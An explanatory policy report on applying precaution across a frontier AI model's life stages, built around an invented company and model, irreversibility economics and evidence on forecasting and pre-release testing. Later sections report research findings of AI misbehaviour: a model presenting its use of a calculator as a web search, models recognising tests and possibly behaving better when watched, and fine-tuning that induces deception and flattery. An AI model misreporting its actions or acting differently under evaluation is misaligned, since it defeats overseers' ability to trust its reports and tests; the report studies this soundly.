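# Where precaution should apply in the life of a frontier AI model

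## What are the stages of a frontier model's life, and what would precaution mean at each?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It can write prose and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, which is set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run the model can use it and also alter it.

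The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides a model's life into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after deployment, and warns that they often overlap. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, used three: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Comparing precautions requires a finer division, because access to the model widens in several steps after training. This report uses seven stages, which are planning, pre-training, post-training, internal use, limited release to partners, public release as a hosted model, and open-weight release. A model need not pass through all of them, and some models may never leave the company that made them.

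### Weak and strong precaution

Precaution means acting to prevent a serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. The idea comes from environmental and health policy, and the usual example is asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Precaution has no agreed definition, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that the European Commission, UNESCO and the European Environment Agency had each proposed its own. Most versions fall between a weak form and a strong one.

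The standard statement of the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can therefore act early, but they still have to choose a measure and defend it.

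The strong form shifts that task to whoever wants to carry on the activity. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defines this form as the principle that regulation should apply by default when an activity poses a serious threat, even if science does not yet fully understand the threat, and that the activity's proponent bears the burden of overcoming that default. American drug approval already works this way, since a manufacturer has to make its case to the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a drug. Applied to AI, the strong form would require the developer to show safety first, to a standard of proof set by law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a common misreading to think the principle requires absolute certainty.

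The best-known critic of the strong form is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he accepts the weak form as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will act. He argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against risk forbids them all. Sachs replies that the principle determines who must prove what, and that a legislature could let the applicant succeed by showing that benefits outweigh costs. This answers Sunstein's objection if the applicant has a workable way to produce that proof, which is difficult for frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

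Both forms appear in the literature on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for putting the burden on developers, who should fully understand the dangers of their products before marketing them. It also describes a weaker form, in which precaution justifies restrictions without requiring them. Developers would usually meet the burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from the start of development to decommissioning, so writing one only in the week before launch defeats much of its purpose.

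### Measures from light to heavy

Precaution also varies in what it makes a developer do. Five kinds of measure matter for frontier models, ranked here by how much freedom they leave the developer:

1. Reporting: the developer tells a regulator or the public what it is building, what it has found and how it handles the risks.
2. Testing: the developer, or an outside group, measures whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.
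3. Required safeguards: the model may not go further without specified protections. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour.
4. Prior approval: someone outside the company has to say yes before the next step, usually by granting a licence.
5. Prohibition: nobody may take the step, for a period or for good.

The order given here is rough, because a four-month testing requirement can burden a developer more than a licence that an agency grants in a week. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm supports further research, somewhat stronger evidence supports public disclosure, and still stronger evidence supports regulatory controls. His scheme would swap the first two steps in the order given here.

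Even under the strong form of the precautionary principle, Sachs allows that the default restriction might be only a warning requirement. A government that follows the weak form can still ban something if it makes the case itself. The strong form fits most naturally with prior approval, where the developer cannot proceed until it has shown what is required. Smith describes several ways to arrange this for AI. One licence, granted before development begins, could impose conditions at every stage. Separate licences could cover the data centre, the training and the deployment. Or the law could require a licence only for deployment and make it depend on how safely the developer had trained the model.

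The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the economist Alan Randall reduced the general form of precautionary rules to three quantities: the strength of the evidence (E), the seriousness of the threat (T) and the potency of the remedy (R). If the evidence and the threat both pass a set level, the remedy must pass one too. Over a model's life, E tends to rise as people test and use the model, while R tends to fall as fewer remedies remain available. Economists use the term "option value" for the added value of keeping a remedy available until more is known.

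### One model from plan to download

Tarnbeck, an invented company, plans to build a model called Alder. In January Alder is a proposal and a budget. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its published policy on catastrophic risk, illustrates what a developer can write down at this stage, such as expected capabilities, intended uses, the planned kind of deployment and the computing power required. Meta then looks for comparable models, its own and other companies', and compares the new model with them during development. Tarnbeck does the same and predicts that Alder will be rather better at programming than its predecessor and have slightly more knowledge of biology. The prediction may be wrong. The amount of training computation is easier to forecast because it follows from the planned size of the model and its training data, so it is a convenient trigger for rules. A compute threshold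 is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Precaution at the planning stage could mean reporting the plan, licensing the data centre or forbidding the training run.

Pre-training starts in March. Tarnbeck's staff have already gathered and cleaned the data, and could have removed dangerous material, such as detailed texts on pathogens, as they did so. The network begins with random weights. It then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way.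 Tarnbeck saves copies during training and can test them, so precaution at this stage can mean tests at fixed intervals and a rule for when to stop. Some companies have written such rules. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve published company safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of them and for halting deployment in nine. Anthropic and Meta have since revised their policies.

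In June the base model goes into post-training, which shapes its behaviour and sharpens particular skills. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. At this stage Alder learns to refuse requests for help with weapons. Someone who has the weights can train that refusal away, and developers themselves keep versions without it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes these "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic has used to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Tarnbeck tests its own helpful-only version of Alder in July and finds that it discovers software vulnerabilities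 far better than Tarnbeck predicted in its January plan. Apart from more testing, the obvious precautions are to require safeguards before anyone puts the model to use and to limit who may run the helpful-only version.

Tarnbeck starts using Alder internally on 1 September. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only by its developer. The length of this period varies. Delaney and colleagues report roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Tarnbeck's engineers use Alder as an agent, a model set up to take many steps using tools with little or no human input between them. It edits the company's code and runs experiments for the next model. No outside customer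 has seen it yet, but it may already have access to training systems and security controls. A cautious developer could narrow those permissions, monitor what the agent does and report the results to a regulator.

In mid-October Tarnbeck gives thirty security firms access so that they can repair vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Anthropic similarly released Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. A limited release can also go to a small percentage of a product's ordinary users, for instance to compare two versions, which Meta calls a controlled deployment. Tarnbeck keeps the weights on its own servers and knows who every partner is. Precaution at this stage consists largely of choosing the partners, setting the terms of use and deciding what the partners must report before access is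 expanded.

By December, Alder is open to the public as a hosted model, which users reach through the provider's servers while the provider keeps the weights. Some people use it in a chat application. Other companies connect their software to it through an API, an interface that lets programs send it requests, and a provider may also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* notes that users of a hosted model never possess it, and that the provider can restrict access and monitor use. Tarnbeck can add a filter overnight, close an account or carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing Alder or restoring an earlier version. But it cannot take back the answers Alder has already given, and a rival may have used them for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of Alder's abilities.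 Tarnbeck also continues to fine-tune Alder after the launch, so this stage overlaps with post-training.

The following summer Tarnbeck publishes the weights. This is an open-weight release, often called open source, although that term normally implies that the training code and a permissive licence are included too. Anyone can now download Alder, run it without Tarnbeck's knowledge and fine-tune it for their own purposes, including to remove its refusals. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain. Partnership on AI notes that after such a release the original developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build on the weights. Tarnbeck can still publish warnings and improved versions, but users can ignore them. Any precaution that depends on controlling the model therefore has to come before publication,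 whether it is a test in which experts try to remove the safeguards, a requirement for prior approval, or a decision to keep the weights private.

The table follows Alder through the seven stages, on the assumption that nobody steals the weights on the way.

| Stage | Who holds the weights | What is known about the model | What the developer can still stop | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
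| Planning | Nobody; they do not exist yet | Planned computation; a forecast of capabilities based on comparable models | The whole project, including the training run | The plan, at little cost beyond preparations already paid for |
| Pre-training | The developer, on its own or rented computers | Early test results from saved copies | The rest of the run and everything after it | The model itself, by deleting the weights; the money spent on computing is gone |
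| Post-training | The developer | Test results with and without safeguards | Further training, and any use of the model | Changes in behaviour, by returning to an earlier copy |
| Internal use | The developer; staff and agents may have access | Test results, plus records of the model's behaviour in daily work | Internal access, tool permissions and any release | Access, and some of the model's work; not leaks or research insights already gained |
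| Limited release to partners | The developer | The same, plus partners' reports | Partners' access and any wider release | Partners' access; not the outputs they have received |
| Public release as a hosted model | The developer | Evidence from wide use, including misuse that tests missed | Accounts, features or the whole service | The current version, by rollback; not harm already done or outputs already copied |
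| Open-weight release | Anyone who has downloaded them | Findings from outside researchers; little about private use | Its own downloads and future releases | Its own listing of the model; not the copies in other hands |

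## Why does irreversibility strengthen the case for precaution?

Most people would say that publishing Alder's weights calls for more care than any earlier step, because Tarnbeck cannot take them back. Economists studying forests and roads formalized this intuition in the 1970s and found that it holds only under certain conditions.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Because they can fell the forest later but cannot bring it back once felled, waiting lets them use whatever they learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a decision-maker should lower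 the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to account for the options it closes off.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner might replace each uncertain future benefit with its average value and then pick the best plan. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions more often than it should, even for a planner who is neutral about risk. Averaging leaves out the planner's ability to respond differently to good and bad news if the forest is kept. Henry called the result the "irreversibility effect".

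The option value here is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, calls this "quasi-option value". Sunstein quotes Fisher's three conditions for it: future costs and benefits are uncertain, that uncertainty may shrink with time, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned the economics into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should take precautions that preserve the "option" of preventing it later. Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle. He argues only that regulators should accept some burden to keep this option, and how much depends on the case.

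Sunstein proposes a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle for worst-case outcomes, because a harm can be permanent without being large. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, he observes, but doesn't call for a special principle. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration covers "serious or irreversible" damage, which, read literally, includes trivial but lasting changes. A French law of 1995, cited in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), refers to damage that is both large and irreversible. The French wording fits Sunstein's argument better, since he thinks a permanent change justifies expensive precautions only if it is for the worse and of some magnitude.

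### Acts, harms and lost control

In discussions of AI, "irreversible" can describe an act, a harm or a loss of control, and each can occur without the others.

An act is irreversible when it is impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. Publishing a model's weights is the standard example. Publishing them may still do no harm, because the model may turn out to be safe. If the model proves good at attacking software, software companies can still repair the flaws it finds, even though nobody can recall the model.

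*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) defines a harm as irreparable when nothing can restore the previous state of affairs, or when whatever can be done is not enough. Death is the clearest example. An act that is easy to reverse, such as hosting a model, can cause irreparable harm, because the model might help someone kill before its provider withdraws it. In his 2008 essay, Sunstein argues that some losses differ in kind from money. People do not value a species on the same scale as money, although they will give up only so much to save it from extinction. He does not think this difference determines how much to spend on precaution, but it should affect how a regulator thinks about the loss, which a single total of costs and benefits can obscure.

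A provider can lose control of a model without an irrevocable act and before any harm occurs. A thief may copy the weights, or a hospital may come to rely on the model so heavily that the provider doesn't dare switch it off. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines irreversibility in a way that fits these cases: a choice made today restricts the choices available later.

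The restriction can also be psychological. American law requires federal officials to study the environmental effects of a project before they commit to it. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer argued that courts deciding whether to halt a project begun without a proper study should consider how reluctant officials are to tear down what they have nearly built. The officials keep the legal power to change course but become less likely to use it. A developer that has announced a launch date and signed up customers may be similarly reluctant to change course.

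Option value applies to irrevocable acts because they usually end someone's control over what follows. Irreparable harm strengthens the case for precaution for a different reason. It makes the possible loss larger, which justifies more precaution even when nobody expects to learn anything by waiting.

### A two-period example

Suppose a hypothetical model yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer could publish the weights now, which would cause a loss of 200 if the model is dangerous. It could wait one period, learn whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it is safe. Or it could host the model now and withdraw it after one period if danger appears, which would limit the loss to 40.

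| Choice | Benefit in period one | Expected benefit in period two | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | 10% of 200 = 20 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish if safe | 0 | 90% of 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Host now, withdraw if dangerous | 10 | 90% of 10 = 9 | 10% of 40 = 4 | 15 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0 | 10 | 10% of 200 = 20 | −10 |

Waiting beats immediate publication by 9 units, although it gives up all of the first period's benefit. Hosting does better still because it keeps that benefit with an expected loss of only 4 units.

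In the bottom row, the developer learns nothing during the delay, so in period two it faces the same 10% chance of danger with only one period of benefit left. Publishing then would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the developer refuses, and waiting is worth 0. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate option value as the difference between what waiting is worth with the new information and what it is worth without it. Here that is 9 − 0 = 9. Publishing at once is also worth 0, so the whole advantage of waiting comes from learning. Even without learning, a cautious person might prefer to wait because they dislike a 10% chance of a very large loss, but that preference is separate from option value.

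Real tests are imperfect. Suppose that a test never fails a safe model but passes some dangerous ones. Publishing a dangerous model brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 200, a net loss of 190. Since one model in ten is dangerous, waiting for the test and publishing only after a pass is worth 9 − 19*m*, where *m* is the share of dangerous models that the test misses. If the test misses a tenth of them, waiting is worth 7.1. If it misses half, publishing after a pass is worth −0.5, so the test is useless here and the developer would do better to publish nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the unreliability of tests before deployment. This unreliability reduces both the value of a delay and the confidence that anyone can place in a launch.

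Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its option value is positive. The economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed Arrow and Fisher's claim that option value is positive, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If the chance of danger falls from 10% to 4%, publishing now is worth 20 − 8 = 12. Waiting is worth 9.6 with learning and 2 without, so the option value is 7.6, but publishing now is still better than waiting. Hosting remains the best choice, with a value of 18. Arrow and Fisher had already made the same point in 1974, when they treated irreversibility as a deduction from an action's benefits, after which the decision-maker weighs benefits against costs as usual.

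Hosting comes out ahead because we assume that withdrawal limits the loss to 40. If withdrawal came so late that the loss reached 100, hosting would be worth 9 at a 10% chance of danger, no more than waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions contains a real option only if the holder has a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A developer that says it can always withdraw a model later has to meet the same conditions.

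People may also misuse flexibility. Sunstein points out that they sometimes gain by giving it up, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, and that regulators may want to limit their future choices to guard against interest groups or their own short-sightedness. For the same reason, a developer might decide before launch under what conditions it would withdraw a model, while it has no revenue from the model to protect.

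### Is everything irreversible?

Every act is irreversible in some sense, as Sunstein concedes, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece cannot spend that July anywhere else. A hosted launch is irreversible too, since users keep the answers they have received. If every act is irreversible, then irreversibility seems to give no reason to treat publication differently from any other step.

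Sunstein treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by how expensive the harm is to undo. People can restore some forests at great expense and some buildings cheaply, but they cannot bring back the dead at all. The option-value argument adds a second test, which is whether later information could give anyone a reason to reverse the act. Publishing the weights of a weak model is permanent, but it gives up little option value because nobody is likely to want to recall them.

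American courts can give weight to irreversibility without letting it decide a case. To get a preliminary injunction, an order that halts an activity while a case proceeds, a plaintiff has to show that irreparable harm is likely, and the judge also considers how serious the harm is. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987, but accepted that such damage is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it.

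### Delay has permanent costs too

Patients may die while a useful medical model awaits testing, and those deaths are as irreversible as deaths caused by a dangerous model. Investment can be irreversible as well. Sunstein notes that much spending on environmental protection is a sunk cost, meaning that it cannot be recovered. Some economists have therefore argued that uncertainty about the climate favours investing less in cutting emissions until more is known. Sunstein concludes that regulators usually face irreversible losses on several sides. He adds that the people who pay to keep society's options open may be those least able to afford it.

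The objection defeats any rule that counts permanent losses on only one side. The appeal courts that presumed environmental damage to be irreparable allowed for permanent losses on the other side too. They would not have closed a logging road if closing it left diseased trees to infect a national forest. The two-period example also counts both sides, because it includes the 10 units that waiting loses in period one. If the first period had been worth 20, publishing now would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 9, so the developer should publish.

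Wrongly publishing a model is a worse mistake than wrongly waiting, because the developer can never correct it. A developer that wrongly waits loses one period's benefit but can still publish later. The difference is smaller when the benefit is urgent, for example when defenders need a model to repair software before attackers find the same flaws.

The money Tarnbeck has already spent on training Alder is gone whether or not it publishes the weights, so that spending is no reason to publish them. Money it has yet to spend is a reason to make some checks before it incurs the large costs. An expensive regulatory duty that proves unnecessary also wastes money that nobody can recover, so regulators have reason to prefer cheap, adjustable measures while the evidence is limited.

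### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Economists who extended the original models raised a more technical objection. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph credit Larry Epstein with showing in 1980 that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had analysed special cases. In Ulph and Ulph's own climate model, the prospect of better information about damage lowers the best level of emission cuts today for most parameter values.

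Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk from a good that may prove toxic, where the damage depends on total consumption over time. Only one of them expects scientific news. This gives it a reason to postpone sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary, a strategy the paper calls "learn then act". But postponing them carries more risk into the future, which is a reason to cut consumption early, or "act then learn".

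Which effect wins depends on how people's welfare, *v*, varies with their consumption. In the model, scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if a quantity called prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

Risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future prompts them to save. Gollier and colleagues' conditions, which they call restrictive but plausible, require relative risk aversion to be below 1 in the common textbook case where it is constant.

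Narain and colleagues replied that the effect holds more widely than this suggests. They note that the original result is secure for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. For other cases, they argue that the condition in Gollier and colleagues' paper is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion but finds an exception when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

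For AI, much depends on whether the decision is all-or-nothing. Publishing a model's weights is close to that, since a developer either lets the public download them or does not, and the original argument applies if waiting brings useful information. A country's spending on safeguards and the speed at which its economy adopts AI are matters of degree. For these decisions, as in climate policy, expecting to learn more can favour either more action now or less.

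How people learn matters as much. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with an oil company that must drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth exploiting. They agree that the case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the information. Two economic models of AI adoption differ on this point. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that adoption should be gradual. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, because problems surface sooner.

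Gans's result is an argument for releasing a model early, but only in a form that the developer can withdraw. Suppose that in the two-period example only use reveals the danger. Waiting is then worth 0. Publishing the weights is also worth 0, because the developer cannot act on what it learns afterwards. Hosting is still worth 15, because the developer can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

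The amount of use needed to learn about a model's dangers also matters. A few wells may reveal as much about an oil field as a hundred, and Fisher and Hanemann argue that the right amount of early development depends on how quickly the information gained from further development diminishes. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real market deployment. Other dangers show up with much less use. For example, Tarnbeck's own tests revealed Alder's skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

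## Is there enough evidence to act before a model is built?

Tarnbeck discovered Alder's skill at finding software vulnerabilities in July, after it had paid for most of the training. In January, it could have stopped the project at almost no cost, but it had no evidence that it should. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this predicament, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

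*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can find mistakes quickly and cheaply and fix them at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the warning signs he looked for in technologies such as nuclear power and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A frontier training run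 shows most of these signs, while a newly launched hosted model is easier to correct.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That requires forecasting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could do. In 1908 nobody could even have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. But Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because some effects are easier to predict than others. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. A new AI model likewise resembles the one before it, so the accuracy of the forecasts matters a lot.

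### What a developer can forecast before training

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could report before a training run, including the dates, the amount of computation, the data (for example, whether it contains biological sequences), the testing plans and the expected level of capability. Companies already have this information, so reporting it would take little effort. Most of it describes what goes into the model, but the expected capability is a forecast, and Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible.

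Developers make such forecasts with scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller models that predict how a larger one will improve with more data and computation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, these laws predict a model's overall error before training but often fail for individual abilities, which can appear abruptly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On other tasks, larger models did worse, improved suddenly or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On one test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's.

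*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by contrast, reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows the training budget predictably. The two results are compatible, since some tasks scale predictably and others do not, but a developer may not know in advance whether a dangerous ability will be one of the predictable ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes a further source of uncertainty, which is that post-training can make models trained with similar amounts of computation differ widely. A compute threshold can therefore pick out models that deserve attention, but it cannot establish what they will be able to do.

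Human forecasters also have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of these people had some professional or academic experience with AI.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
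| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest error was in cybersecurity, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One such outcome proves little, since events with a 30% chance often happen. But Epoch AI read the forecasters' written reasons and found that many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help.

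The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored an earlier tournament in which experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* later combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

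A developer can draw on private experiments, so it may predict more accurately than these forecasters. But their forecasts on cybersecurity and biology were too reassuring, so a reassuring forecast is a poor reason to skip later tests. The evidence available before training seldom shows that a particular model will be dangerous, but it is good enough to justify reporting the plan, booking outside testers and agreeing on conditions for stopping.

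Some precautions don't depend on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because they pass their tests. Removing detailed texts on pathogens from the training data is a similar decision. If it has few drawbacks, it is worth doing even when the developer expects the model to be weak at biology.

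### What partly trained models show

Once training starts, the developer can test saved copies of the model and extrapolate from the results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on public records of such copies to predict later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard scaling law.

Abrupt gains are harder to predict. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to predict when a model would form "induction heads", small mechanisms that let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The researchers watched for an internal precursor and fixed their method before a blind test, which it passed. It also raised no false alarms in 18 training runs in which they had blocked the ability. This is encouraging, but an induction head is far simpler than the ability to break into a computer network.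 One training run is also an imperfect guide to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that runs with different random starting points usually develop abilities at similar stages, but some differ substantially.

Developers also want to know how post-training will change a model's behaviour, since training on a narrow set of flawed examples can make a model misbehave much more broadly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets in all, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. This produced over 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given model worse. They held back the five most capable models for the final test, to imitate a developer who knows only weaker models.

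Leading AI models did no better than guessing when asked directly. On a test where chance is 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. In another method, an AI auditor read the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour, and a simple statistical model combined that rating with other information, such as how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged before. This method scored 69.7%, which makes it useful for choosing which datasets to inspect, but it is still wrong about three times in ten. The study measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, not open conversation.

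### What tests and internal use miss

The most direct evidence on how well tests predict behaviour after release comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted misbehaviour in the replacements and, after release, in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

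OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that simulating deployment gave estimates of how often each kind of behavior would occur that were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For the kinds whose frequency changed by at least that much, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13, about as good as chance.

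The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

Models can recognise ordinary tests, and may behave better when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from tests or real use, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Tests also cannot cover every use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its instructions and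 tools.

Internal use fills some of these gaps. It can begin soon after training. Delaney and colleagues, for example, mention a 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. Daily work then shows how the model handles long tasks in real computer systems. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 agents to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same job. Another model imitated the tools' responses, because letting an untested model act on live systems could have caused the damage the researchers wanted to predict. In this simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, which gave OpenAI a warning before the model did any real work.

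However, employees don't represent the public, since few of them are trying to defraud someone or asking for help in a personal crisis. Wide use brings in people who are, and it also exposes rare failures and kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list. OpenAI looks for this unlisted misbehaviour by having AI models search past conversations for moments when a user's mood worsened and check whether the model the user was talking to caused this.

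Most of this evidence belongs to the developer. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside regulator could therefore learn something from public data, but less than the developer knows. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how the people a technology affects would get a say in controlling it. People affected by frontier models also lack much of the evidence they would need to take part.

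### Gradual release as a way of learning

If wide use reveals what tests miss, a developer should release a model in steps, watch what happens and expand access only when the results are good. This is close to what Collingridge recommended. Gradual release also improves the next forecast, because OpenAI's method depends on conversations from earlier releases. It works well for a fault like calculator hacking, which occurred in 35 of every 100,000 responses. At that rate, even a small pilot would reveal the fault, and the developer could correct it before most users had access.

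Releasing a model gradually and fixing problems as they appear works badly for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A pilot of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, while a billion conversations would include about a hundred. A developer could fix a problem like offensive answers after the first few complaints, but if the failure were a successful attack on a power grid, the first case would be the disaster, and gradual release would only have delayed it.

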